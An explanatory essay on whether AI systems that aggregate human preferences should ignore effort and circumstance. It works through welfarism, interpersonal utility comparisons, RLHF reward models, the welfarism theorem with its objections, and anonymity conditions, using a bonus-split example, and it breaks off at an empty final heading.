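# Should AI ignore effort and circumstance when it aggregates human preferences?

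## Combining people's preferences, and the facts about people that may be left out

Social choice theory is the study of how to produce a single ranking of a group's options from what each member wants or how well each member fares. Economists and philosophers developed it with voting and public policy in mind. It applies to artificial intelligence because a system that serves many people has to act on conflicting preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that aligning an AI system (getting it to act as people want) becomes a social choice problem as soon as its decisions affect more than one person.

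Suppose a firm has an AI system divide a $1,000 bonus between two colleagues, Mira and Paul, for a shared project. Mira worked evenings for a month to finish it, and Paul did almost nothing. Many people would want to know that before dividing the money. They might also want to know why Paul did so little, and would judge the case differently if he had spent the month nursing his father, or if Mira had her evenings free only because her family pays for child care. Welfarism, an influential position in welfare economics, holds that such facts matter only through their effect on how well off people are.

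A welfarist can still count effort through its effects on well-being. If the month of work exhausted Mira, she is worse off, and a welfarist counts that. If paying her more gets the next project done and everyone gains, a welfarist counts that too. Once all the effects on anyone's well-being are counted, a welfarist gives no further weight to the fact that she did the work.

Language models already face tasks of this sort, and not always well. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had several models divide resources among people and found that the answers did not match human preferences about distribution. The models also failed to use money to even out an unequal division. (Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.)

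### Utilities, and what the numbers mean

An alternative is any option that the group might rank, such as a policy, a division of money, or a chatbot's answer. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) defines it as a complete description of everything that matters to society, so the description includes Mira's evenings. The dispute is over whether the group's ranking may depend on them. A person's preference is an ordering of the alternatives from better to worse. A utility is a number for how well off a person is in an alternative. A profile lists this information for every person and every alternative. A social ranking is the group's ordering of the alternatives, which some rule derives from the profile. A non-welfare attribute is any fact about a person or an alternative other than utility levels, such as effort, family wealth, disability, membership of a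 group, or whether someone's rights were respected.

Here is a profile for the bonus, with invented numbers.

| | $500 each | $700 to Mira, $300 to Paul | $300 to Mira, $700 to Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's utility | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Paul's utility | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Lower of the two | 4 | 1 | 3 |

What these numbers mean depends on whether one takes utility to be ordinal or cardinal. If it is ordinal, Mira's row shows only that she does best with $700, next best with $500 and worst with $300. Replacing 6, 5 and 3 with 100, 2 and 1 would not change its meaning. If utility is cardinal, the sizes of one person's gains and losses are also meaningful, so the row implies that Mira loses twice as much by dropping from $500 to $300 as she gains by rising from $500 to $700. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

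None of this yet relates Mira to Paul, which requires an interpersonal comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (Mira is better off than Paul under the equal split) from comparisons of units (Paul's loss is three times Mira's gain). The difference matters for ranking the divisions. If Mira's row is multiplied by ten, it reads 50, 60, 30. For someone who denies that utilities are comparable between people, this changes nothing, because her order and the proportions between her gains stay the same. But the sums are now 54, 61 and 35, so a rule that adds utilities switches from the equal split to the division that favours Mira. The lower figures in each division are now 4, 1 and 5, so a rule that favours the worse-off person switches from the equal split to the division that favours Paul.

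Comparing levels between people is enough for the worst-off rule but not for the sum. Squaring every number in the original table keeps all the levels in order, so the worst-off rule still ranks the three divisions the same way. But the sums become 41, 37 and 34, which reverses the order of the two unequal divisions. A rule that adds therefore needs comparable units. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow assumed that only each person's own ordering is available, with no comparisons of levels or units between people. His impossibility theorem depends on that assumption.

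Even a table that listed every utility on a perfect common scale would leave out Mira's evenings, so someone reading it could not tell which of the two did the work.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Nobody hands an AI developer a table of utilities. Developers mostly collect choices, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual route from those choices to a model's behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator, a person whose judgements the developer uses in training, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model, a function *r* that gives each response a score. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between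 their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A wins half the time when the gap is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its original behavior.

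Suppose annotators choose A over B in 70% of comparisons. From that pair alone, the method gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether every annotator wavers and picks A seven times in ten, or seven in ten annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. As Halpern and colleagues note, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The resulting score belongs to no particular person, although it looks like a cardinal utility. Its size reflects how often people chose one response over another, not how much anyone gains.

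The training record contains only the prompt, the response the annotator preferred and the one they rejected, with nothing about who the annotator was. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "hidden ballot in the loss function", meaning that the training objective works as a voting rule, whether or not anyone meant to choose one. Pooled feedback therefore also omits effort and circumstance, but because of the data format. Welfarists have an argument for leaving those facts out and want utilities put in, whereas the standard pipeline has neither the argument nor utilities in the welfarist's sense.

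### Where effort and circumstance can enter

Effort and circumstance matter most obviously for the people a decision affects, such as whether Mira worked hard or Paul started with less. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on human preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, where similar questions arise about patients and recipients, and much more is at stake than a bonus.

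Attributes of the people whose preferences the developer counts can also matter, and these people are often not the ones affected by the decision. The annotators who shape a model's answers about kidney allocation, for example, need not be patients. An annotator's group, expertise or stake in the outcome may be relevant, but whether the annotator worked hard in life seems beside the point. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies a cost-saving practice in which an AI simulator guesses how people would choose instead of the developer asking them. The guesses are worse for some people than for others, and the paper's method allocates a limited budget of real human answers accordingly, with extra priority for any group the application designates. When the method favoured such a group along with poorly represented individuals, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the average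 gap in predictive quality between training on simulated labels alone and training on true ones. The paper calls its objective a social welfare function over "utilities", but those utilities measure how accurate a person's labels are. The method uses annotators' attributes to decide whose answers to collect, and doesn't address what the people affected deserve.

Finally, effort and circumstance can be what the preferences are about. People often want others to get what they worked for. Experimenters study this with "spectators", who divide money between other people. In the set-up of *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), two workers compete for a prize, some mix of performance and luck decides who wins, and a spectator may then move earnings from the winner to the loser. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) contains a small model of what such a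 spectator does. Say the spectator thinks that the worse performer should get a share *f* of the money, but cannot see performance and knows only the chance π that the winner really did perform better. The loser's fair share is then *f* with probability π and 1 − *f* otherwise, and the transfer that minimises the expected squared error is

r = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

If *f* is 20%, the loser gets 20% of the money when the better performer certainly won, 35% when π is three quarters, and 50% when the result was a coin toss. In the coin-toss case *f* has no effect, so spectators split the money equally whether their views about merit are strong or weak.

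An answer for one of these places does not settle the others. A committee can ignore its members' attributes when counting votes, giving each member one vote, and still vote to pay by results, which rewards effort. Conversely, a hospital might give doctors' judgements extra weight when training a triage system and still not allow triage to depend on whether a patient brought the illness on himself.

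### Wanting something for oneself, and wanting it all things considered

The committee case depends on two meanings of "preference". Paul may know that he would be better off with $700 and still think Mira should have it. His welfare preference, which concerns only how his own life goes, ranks the division that favours him first, while his all-things-considered preference, which includes his views on fairness, ranks the division that favours her first.

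Arrow made nearly the same distinction. He called a person's ordering by direct consumption "tastes" and the ordering that adds general standards of equity "values". He thought that a social optimum depends on values, and that markets respond only to tastes. He also saw that the distinction is hard to maintain. Formally, a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land is no different from his distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Most of us would count the first preference and ignore the second, but Arrow insisted that deciding which preferences count is itself a value judgement.

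How the bonus is split depends heavily on which preference ordering goes into the rule. If both colleagues report what they want all things considered, both rank the $700 for Mira first, and any rule that respects unanimity chooses it. The rule then rewards effort without any information about who worked, because the colleagues' preferences already take effort into account. If they report their welfare preferences instead, Mira and Paul disagree, and the rule has to weigh her preferences against his.

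It would be a stretch to call the unanimous case a success for welfarism. Blackorby and Bossert use "utility" to mean well-being in a comprehensive sense, and they do not assume that people's preferences accord with it. Work on AI often distinguishes the two less strictly. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure the welfare a person gets from a deployed model by the utility it generates for that person, and they treat that same utility as driving the person's choices between options. But when someone chooses which patient should get a kidney, the choice may well express a view of fairness, and satisfying that view need not make the chooser's own life better.

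Others doubt that preferences of either sort are the right input. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and that people adapt their wants to what they have known. So someone who has had little opportunity may ask for little. Their circumstances have then already shaped the preference, and a developer who counts it at face value passes the disadvantage on without recording it.

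In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that current techniques conflate annotators' judgements under one norm, such as helpfulness, with their preferences all things considered. An annotator told to pick the more helpful of two answers might pick the one that explains how to hide income from the tax office, even though they would prefer that the model never give it.

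### What the disagreement is about

May the social ranking put one alternative above another if each person has the same utility in both, and the alternatives differ only in non-welfare attributes, such as who worked or whose rights someone violated? A related question concerns two separate situations. If a second firm has the same table of utilities as the first, but Paul did the work there and Mira did not, may the two firms rank the divisions differently?

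Welfarists answer no to both questions. Blackorby and Bossert rest their case mainly on the first answer. They support it by citing the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that one alternative should rank above another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, society risks empty gestures that help nobody and may hurt some. They do value liberty and autonomy, but as means to well-being.

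Those who answer yes disagree considerably with one another. Some hold that rights limit what may be done to a person, whatever the utilities are. Gabriel mentions these rights and adds that principles for decisions about groups may take into account the choices people have made. Others care about desert, and for them Mira's month of evenings may be enough. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) applies a third view, luck egalitarianism, to automated decisions. Luck egalitarians want to correct inequalities that come from brute luck, which a person did nothing to invite, but not those that result from a risk someone chose to take. They would need to know about Paul's father before deciding about the bonus, and even then they might not help Paul. One example in that literature is a parent who stays at home to care for a child, knowing that it may lower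 lifetime earnings. On a strict reading of luck egalitarianism, the parent must bear that loss, which critics think is far too harsh.

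## Welfarism: ranking outcomes by people's utilities alone

With Mira's utility first and Paul's second, the bonus table shrinks to three lists: (5, 4) for the equal split, (6, 1) for $700 to Mira, and (3, 5) for $700 to Paul. A welfarist has an ordering of all such lists, settles on it before hearing about anyone's evenings or sick father, and ranks alternatives by where their lists fall in it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, give the exact definition. Let U(x) be the list of everyone's utilities in alternative x. A rule is welfarist if there is a single ordering R of utility lists such that, in every profile and for any two alternatives,

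x is at least as good as y if and only if U(x) R U(y)

The word "single" excludes a rule that orders lists by their sums when Mira did the work and by their lowest entries when Paul did. Within each firm, this rule ranks outcomes by utilities alone, but it is not welfarist, because which ordering it uses depends on who did the work.

### What the definition leaves open

Utilitarians use one particular ordering, in which the list with the larger sum comes out on top. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, explains that economists typically write social welfare as a function W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) of people's utilities, and call it utilitarian only when W is the sum. Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, whom *Human Welfare* in the London Review of Books quotes, likewise call utilitarianism "a species of welfarist consequentialism", the one that simply adds. (Consequentialism is the view that one should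 choose actions by the states of affairs they lead to.)

Other welfarists use the worst-off rule. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, use an example with two people whose utilities are (40, 70) in one outcome and (50, 50) in the other. A utilitarian prefers the first outcome because its total is higher, 110 against 100. Someone who follows the worst-off rule prefers the second because its lowest utility is higher, 50 against 40. Neither needs to know anything about the two people except their utilities.

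The definition limits only the information a rule may use. A rule that ranked outcomes with the lowest total utility highest, and so preferred misery, would satisfy it. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* distinguishes this weak, information-theoretic welfarism from a stronger form, which holds that what is good for people matters ethically in its own right. Most self-described welfarists presumably hold something like the stronger view, but the theorem below concerns the weak one.

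A welfarist need not accept Jeremy Bentham's view that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. Blackorby and colleagues think that view is too narrow and want an account that covers every aspect of a good life, including health, autonomy, liberty, understanding, accomplishment, satisfying work and good relationships. They favour James Griffin's list of the elements of a good life and Wayne Sumner's theory of happiness as satisfaction with one's life. Even Sen's own theory, which values a person's opportunities as well as their achievements, could supply the utilities, provided that someone first ranks all combinations of the two by how good they are for the person.

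Welfarists also don't have to think that people are selfish or should be. Blackorby and colleagues want utility to measure self-interest, but they count being a moral agent as part of a good life. They need to restrict utility to self-interest because people's all-things-considered preferences also concern things well outside their own lives. *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* describes someone who meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants him to recover, and never sees him again. The stranger recovers, but the well-wisher never finds out. It's implausible that the recovery makes the well-wisher's life go better, so a utility number that rose because of it would measure something other than well-being.

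Finally, welfarism need not cover all of morality. Ng (1990), who defends the view, applies it only to judging consequences, so we can still call the motive behind an action good when its consequences are bad. A welfarist manager can admire Mira for her month of evenings and still ignore those evenings when ranking the divisions.

### Effort as a cause of well-being, and as evidence of it

Welfarist rules can favour the worse off, so welfarism is not the conservative doctrine it is sometimes taken for. Some, such as the worst-off rule, give the worse off priority directly. Utilitarianism gives no special weight to equality, but it often favours the poor too. Blackorby and colleagues note that this happens when an extra dollar does less for people the more they already have. Suppose, for example, that each person's utility is the square root of the money they have. Moving $100 from someone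 with $900 to someone with $100 lowers the first person's utility from 30 to about 28.3 and raises the second's from 10 to about 14.1, so the sum goes up.

Facts about people also matter to a welfarist when they affect utilities, as Mira's exhaustion does, or the incentive that a reward creates. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of a market in kidneys and list several objections a welfarist can make to it. Sellers may put a short-term gain ahead of their long-term well-being, or know too little about what they are agreeing to. Buyers may have more bargaining power than desperate sellers. The market may also make well-being more unequal and encourage criminals to obtain organs. So even someone who cares only about utilities needs to know many facts about sellers' circumstances to judge whether such a market is a good idea.

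Facts about people's circumstances can also be evidence of their utilities. A manager can't look up utilities, so she has to estimate them. If Paul spent the month nursing his father, he is probably tired and short of money, and another $200 may do more for him than she had assumed. Age, disability and income can also help her estimate, as can preferences. Blackorby and colleagues decline to treat preferences as an independent kind of non-welfare attribute because they reveal well-being, at least when people are informed, rational and autonomous adults.

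In practice, a welfarist may ask as many questions about Paul's month as a luck egalitarian would. The welfarist would stop asking sooner only if everyone's utility in every division were known for certain.

### How the theorem works

A long-standing theorem in social choice theory derives welfarism from simpler conditions. In earlier versions, only utilities differed from one profile to the next. Non-welfare facts stayed fixed, so the theorem could not show how a rule used them. Blackorby and colleagues included these facts in the profile. For each alternative, their profiles give everyone's utilities, some information about society (such as whether the press is free) and some about each person (such as length of life, a taste for classical music, or a propensity to work hard).

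They then impose three conditions. Unlimited domain requires the rule to rank the alternatives for every logically possible profile. Pareto indifference requires it to rank two alternatives as equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Binary independence requires the ranking of two alternatives to depend only on the information about those two, including attributes as well as utilities.

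Binary independence alone still allows a ranking to take effort into account. A manager could add up the utilities in each division and give 3 extra points to any division in which the person who did the work is better off. In Mira's firm, the equal split scores 12, $700 to Mira scores 10, and $700 to Paul scores 8. In the other firm, where Paul did the work, the equal split scores 9, $700 to Mira scores 7, and $700 to Paul scores 11, so $700 to Paul comes first. The manager needs only the facts about two divisions to compare them, and she can apply her method to any profile. But she violates Pareto indifference. If Mira has utility 5 and Paul has utility 4 in two alternatives, and Mira did the work in one and Paul in the other, the manager scores the first at 12 and the second at 9.

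Blackorby and colleagues show that no rule can meet all three conditions and still respond to attributes. In the example of the two firms, x is the equal split and y gives Mira $700. Their proof shows that both firms must rank x and y the same way, although Mira did the work in one and Paul in the other. It links the firms by adding two more alternatives, z and w, and two imaginary profiles.

| Profile | x | y | z | w |
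|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | (5, 4), Mira worked | (6, 1), Mira worked | anything | anything |
| Link A | (5, 4), Mira worked | (6, 1), Mira worked | (5, 4), Paul worked | (6, 1), Paul worked |
| Link B | (5, 4), Paul worked | (6, 1), Paul worked | (5, 4), Paul worked | (6, 1), Paul worked |
| Second firm | (5, 4), Paul worked | (6, 1), Paul worked | anything | anything |

Unlimited domain guarantees that the rule has a ranking for both links. The proof then goes down the table.

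1. The first firm and link A contain the same information about x and y. By binary independence, they rank x and y the same way.
2. In link A, x has the same utilities as z, and y the same as w. By Pareto indifference, x and z are equally good, and so are y and w. Whichever way x compares with y, then, z compares with w.
3. Links A and B contain the same information about z and w, so by binary independence they rank z and w the same way.
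4. In link B, x again has the same utilities as z, and y the same as w, so x compares with y as z does with w.
5. Link B and the second firm contain the same information about x and y, so they rank x and y the same way.

The two firms therefore agree on x and y, and the same steps work for any utilities and attributes. With only three alternatives, the proof uses the one other than x and y in four linking profiles and applies the same two moves.

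This shows that attributes are irrelevant. A similar argument shows that the names of the alternatives are irrelevant too, so any two alternatives with the lists (5, 4) and (6, 1) get the same relative ranking in any profile. We can then define R by how the rule ranks alternatives with any given pair of lists. R is transitive because, for any three lists, there is a profile in which three alternatives have them, and the rule ranks those alternatives transitively. Conversely, any rule that ranks alternatives by a single ordering of utility lists satisfies Pareto indifference and binary independence. Given unlimited domain, welfarism is therefore equivalent to those two conditions together.

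The paper also gives an example, with two people and four alternatives, of what can happen without unlimited domain. The attribute is whether a person is fat or thin. The domain allows any utilities but only two attribute profiles. The second person is always thin, while the first is fat, thin, thin and fat across the four alternatives in the first profile, and thin, fat, fat and thin in the second. The rule adds up the utilities under the first profile and uses a Gini ordering under the second, which here adds the better-off person's utility to three times the worse-off person's.

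The lists (40, 70) and (50, 50) have sums of 110 and 100, so (40, 70) ranks higher under the first attribute profile. Their Gini scores are 70 + 3 × 40 = 190 and 50 + 3 × 50 = 200, so (50, 50) ranks higher under the second. The rule makes the importance of inequality depend on body shape, yet it meets both remaining conditions. It satisfies Pareto indifference because both of its orderings treat alternatives with the same list as equally good. It satisfies binary independence because every alternative's attributes differ between the two profiles, so the condition never requires the two orderings to agree. The linking profiles that would have exposed the inconsistency are outside the domain here.

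### Tax and torture

Blackorby and colleagues regard binary independence as hard to give up, since a rule that violates it ranks two alternatives differently even though every fact about them is the same. Critics of welfarism usually attack Pareto indifference instead. The best-known argument against it is Sen's (1979), which Nagahisa and Suga (2018) present in *Arrovian Social Choice with Non-Welfare Attributes* using two cases. In one, a government can tax a rich person and give the money to a poor one. In the other, a miserable policeman can torture a romantic dreamer.

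| | No tax | Tax | No torture | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich person, or dreamer | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Poor person, or policeman | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The utilities are the same in both cases, so a welfarist who supports the tax has to support the torture. Utilitarians and followers of the worst-off rule both support the tax, because it raises the sum of utilities from 14 to 15 and the lower utility from 4 to 7. Nagahisa and Suga call this result stupid. They think freedom from torture should count as a non-welfare attribute, and that a difference in such attributes should decide between two alternatives that give everyone the same utility. They propose conditional welfarism, which sorts alternatives into groups that share the relevant attributes and applies Pareto indifference only within a group. The first three columns of the table would belong to one group and the torture to another.

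One reply is that the numbers in the torture columns are wrong. If utility covers everything that makes a life go well, torture lowers it by damaging the dreamer's health, autonomy and peace of mind, and that loss is very unlikely to be as small as the loss from a tax. The policeman's gain also looks doubtful if being a decent person is part of living well. With realistic numbers, such as a fall from 10 to 1 for the dreamer, the sum and the worst-off rule both reject the torture.

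This reply answers our first reaction to the table well, since that reaction probably comes partly from knowing what torture is like. But it doesn't refute the example, because Sen can make the tax heavier or the torture milder until the two losses really are equal, and many people will still see a difference.

At that point the welfarist needs Goodin's principle that whatever is better must be better for someone. Pareto indifference follows, because if everyone is equally well off in two alternatives, neither is better for anybody, so neither is better. In Sen's example, the principle still allows someone to support the tax and oppose the torture, since the tax benefits the poor person and preventing the torture benefits the dreamer. It rules out the claim that the society with the tax is better than the society with the torture even though each person fares equally well in both, because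 the difference would then benefit nobody.

Some philosophers give that answer. Heathwood (2010) describes the view that some people deserve to be badly off, so making their lives worse makes the world better. For anyone who holds this view, appealing to Goodin's principle assumes what is in dispute. But a drawback of the view is that it can imply we should harm someone when nobody gains. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have a related theorem about rules that make everyone worse off. People who merely want effort to count for something may not want to go that far. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, notes that many accept Goodin's principle for a fixed group of people, while it has well-known problems when a choice affects who will exist.

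### Wanting little

The reply about torture depends on a comprehensive account of well-being, and Blackorby and colleagues admit that without one their axioms would lose much of their appeal. One reason is that people can adapt their desires to bad circumstances, a problem Sen raised long before Gabriel did. Sen's examples include the battered slave and the tamed housewife, who "may have the courage to desire little". If utility measured only how far people's desires are satisfied, such a person could score as high as someone with a far better life, and a rule that favours the worse off would give her no priority.

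Blackorby and colleagues answer that utility should reflect what people would want for themselves if they were fully informed and, possibly, autonomous. Information alone may not be enough, since someone can know exactly what she is missing and have stopped wanting it. Requiring autonomy helps more, but applying that requirement means asking what shaped her desires, which is a question about her circumstances. So a welfarist who takes Sen's worry seriously must consider circumstances to work out people's utilities, and can ignore them only after that.

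A comprehensive account of utility also can't include everything. Accomplishment is already on the list, so a month's work that Mira is proud of makes her better off. If "getting what one deserves" were added, Mira's evenings would raise her utility in every division that pays her more, and a rule that adds utilities could reward effort for its own sake. This would save Pareto indifference, but only by counting as utility the consideration that welfarists wanted to exclude.

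### Can effort and well-being vary freely?

The proof needs unlimited domain to supply its links. The obvious objection is that effort and well-being don't vary independently. Blackorby and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which an extreme disability may limit how well a life can go. They answer that profiles serve to test principles, and that a principle should handle unlikely cases too.

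They also mention that one could let the possible attributes depend on the utility list, which would rule out impossible combinations. The proof would still hold, because the links above pair each list only with attributes that already accompany it in one of the two firms. Objecting that hard work is tiring, or that few people are both severely disabled and very well off, is therefore not enough to refute the proof.

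A different feature of effort causes more trouble. In link A, Mira did the work in some alternatives and Paul did it in others. When a manager sits down to divide a bonus, the month is over, and whoever did the work did it under every division she can choose. Suppose that a rule only has to handle profiles like that, in which one person is the worker throughout. It could then count the worker's utility four times and the other person's once, with these results:

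| | $500 each | $700 to Mira, $300 to Paul | $300 to Mira, $700 to Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira worked | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Paul worked | 21 | 10 | 23 |

Each firm gives $700 to the person who did the work, although the utilities are the same in both. Within a firm, two divisions of the money with the same utilities always get the same score, so the rule respects Pareto indifference. Like the fat-and-thin rule, it respects binary independence because no alternative has the same attributes in both firms. It also satisfies joint anonymity, so it isn't biased towards Mira as such. If the two colleagues swapped both their utilities and their work records, the ranking would stay the same. The restriction to two body-shape profiles was artificial, but the restriction here arises because the past is fixed.

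A welfarist can say that a real principle should also compare a world in which Mira did the work with one in which Paul did. If it must, the links come back and the theorem applies. A complete theory of the good may need that comparison, but a manager dividing a bonus does not, and for decisions like hers unlimited domain seems the weakest of the three premises.

Nebel records another challenge, which treats an alternative as a full description of a state of affairs. Such a description fixes how well off everyone is, so utilities can't vary and there is only one profile. Blackorby and colleagues point out that Pareto indifference alone is then enough for welfarism, but the result barely restricts how alternatives can be ranked. If no two alternatives have the same utility list, Pareto indifference rules out nothing, and one could rank all the alternatives by how hard people worked and still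 satisfy the formal definition of welfarism.

### Scales, and choices without a ranking

Morreau and Weymark criticize the theorem from within welfarism. Suppose a society adds up utilities when everyone has at least 25, and otherwise chooses the outcome that is best for the worst off. Between (40, 70) and (50, 50), it chooses the first. Now everyone's well-being falls by half, and the lists become (20, 35) and (25, 25). Somebody in the first list is below the minimum, so the society switches to the second. Then a statistician halves the unit of measurement, which returns the lists to (40, 70) and (50, 50) and raises the minimum to 50. Nobody's well-being has changed since the fall, so the society should stick with the second. But a rule based only on the numbers must treat this case like the original and choose the first.

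Their remedy is to include the measurement scale in the profile and to apply Pareto indifference and binary independence only while the scale stays the same. This gives one ordering of utility lists for each scale. In the framework of Blackorby and colleagues, the scale would count as non-welfare information, and the theorem would wrongly exclude it. Morreau and Weymark add that applying Pareto indifference only where the non-welfare information is the same would make welfarism conditional on that information, much as Nagahisa and Suga want. But a welfarist can accept the scale and still ignore effort. The scale is part of what the number 40 means for Mira, just as "metres" is part of what a length of 40 means, while her evenings are a further fact about her.

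Nebel questions the proof's largely undiscussed assumption that society has a transitive ranking at all. He gives an example with eight people.

| | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3, each | Persons 4 to 8, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A person's harm under an option is the gap between the utility she gets from it and the most she could get from any available option. The rule ignores harms less than half as large as the greatest harm they compete with, adds up the rest, and picks the option with the smallest total. When all three options are available, the rule ignores the harms of 1 to persons 4 to 8 because they compete with a harm of 3 to person 1. The totals are 4 for a, 3 for b and 7 for c, so the rule picks b. Without option a, person 1 gets 0 either way, so the small harms count again. The totals are then 5 for b and 4 for c, and the rule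 picks c. No single ranking of the three options could lead to both choices, even though the rule uses only utilities.

The proof relies on transitivity in its second and fourth steps. Without it, two alternatives with the same utilities could tie with each other while only one of them beats a third, perhaps because of who worked. Nebel shows that welfarists can replace transitivity with a weaker requirement that has two parts. Two alternatives with the same utilities must be either both acceptable choices or both unacceptable, and adding or removing options that merely duplicate another option's utilities must not affect the choice. Together with a version of independence, a flexible domain and enough alternatives, these conditions again imply welfarism. So giving up on a social ranking is not enough to let effort count.

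The entries in the lists don't have to be utilities for the mathematics to work. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, suggest that the entries could summarise people's life expectancy or their opportunities. Nebel goes further and lets them include which of a person's rights are respected, or how deserving or responsible the person is. He calls the resulting view individualism, because everything that matters is still a fact about some individual. Mira's entry for the $700 would then be "6, and did the work", and Pareto indifference would apply only to alternatives that match in both respects. The proof stays the same, and the rule it permits may reward her for the evenings. Welfarists who want to count only utilities therefore have to rely on Goodin's principle rather than on the theorem.

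## Anonymity: what may not depend on who a person is

A rule can rank outcomes by utilities alone and still be biased. Suppose the manager adds up utilities but counts Mira's twice, regardless of who did the work. The equal split then scores 14, giving $700 to Mira scores 13, and giving $700 to Paul scores 11. The rule is welfarist because it always ranks outcomes by the same ordering of utility lists. Blackorby and colleagues use a similar rule, which gives one person a weight of 2 and everybody else a weight of 1, to show that welfarism does not guarantee impartiality.

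The manager may reply that Mira gets double weight because she is hardworking. If she works hard in every alternative and there is only one profile, nobody can refute this explanation. The rankings would be the same if she got double weight because she is the manager's niece. *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) argues that separating the two explanations requires a profile in which she is not hardworking. If she keeps her double weight in that profile, her work was not the reason for it.

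Engineers meet the same ambiguity. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on welfarist traffic control, treats anonymity as an optional requirement that agents who differ only in their labels be treated equally, and notes that it may not be appropriate where there are predetermined priorities. For example, a road authority might want ambulances to go first but use a formula that takes in only how much each vehicle saves. It would then have to give a larger weight to, say, vehicle number 7, and the formula would not show whether that vehicle was an ambulance or the mayor's car.

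### Swapping utilities, and swapping whole people

Standard anonymity requires the social ranking to stay the same when people swap utilities and nothing else changes. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) uses a similar condition, in which people swap preferences but keep their own outcomes.

We can see how this affects effort by going back to the rule that counts the worker's utility four times and the other person's once. Here a is the equal split, b gives $700 to Mira, and c gives $700 to Paul. The letters are only labels, so after a swap, b can stand for a division that suits Paul best.

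| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira worked, with utilities (5, 4), (6, 1) and (3, 5) | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Utilities swapped, Mira still the worker | 21 | 10 | 23 |
| Utilities and work records both swapped | 24 | 25 | 17 |

If Mira and Paul swap only their utilities, b falls from first place to last, so the rule violates standard anonymity. But Mira is still the one who worked for a month of evenings, so b has gone from the best division for the person who did the work to the worst. Anyone who thinks effort matters would expect the ranking to change. Requiring it to stay the same assumes that effort doesn't matter, which the argument was supposed to establish.

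Joint anonymity moves the work records along with the utilities. Only facts about society as a whole, such as freedom of the press, stay in place. The rule that favours the worker passes, as the last row shows. The rule that always counts Mira twice fails, because its scores change from 14, 13 and 11 to 13, 8 and 13. Blackorby and colleagues consider joint anonymity easy to defend, because it allows attributes to matter and excludes only the claim that someone's identity justifies special treatment regardless of the other facts.

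What joint anonymity forbids depends on what counts as an attribute. If sex counts, a rule that gives men's utilities double weight satisfies joint anonymity, because the swap exchanges people's sexes along with their utilities. Joint anonymity therefore offers little protection against discrimination, and stronger protection requires a separate argument about which attributes a rule may use.

There is also a loophole if the list of attributes includes fingerprints, since only Mira can have Mira's. No possible profile gives them to Paul, so the swap can never take place, and even the rule that always counts Mira twice passes. Blackorby and colleagues close the loophole by assuming that every attribute open to one person is open to all. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002), an earlier version of the same work, built in this assumption by using one set of possible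 attributes for everybody.

### What joint anonymity adds to welfarism

Together with the three conditions that imply welfarism, joint anonymity requires the ordering of utility lists to ignore who has which utility. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) must rank as equally good.

Suppose a welfarist rule satisfies joint anonymity and puts x, where Mira has utility 1 and Paul has 0, above y, where Mira has 0 and Paul has 1. If we swap both their utilities and their attributes, x has the list (0, 1) and y has (1, 0), and joint anonymity keeps x above y. But a welfarist rule uses the same ordering of lists in both profiles, so it would have to put (1, 0) both above and below (0, 1). That is impossible, so the two lists must tie. With more people, swapping two at a time can produce any rearrangement.

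The sum and the worst-off rule both pass this test, but giving Mira double weight fails it. Blackorby and colleagues thus reach an ordering as impartial as standard anonymity requires, without first assuming that effort is irrelevant.

The other three conditions exclude effort from the ordering, and joint anonymity then removes the only remaining bias, which is towards particular people. So joint anonymity can help to produce an ordering that gives the worker no extra weight, even though the condition itself allows such weight.

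### Where effort drops out

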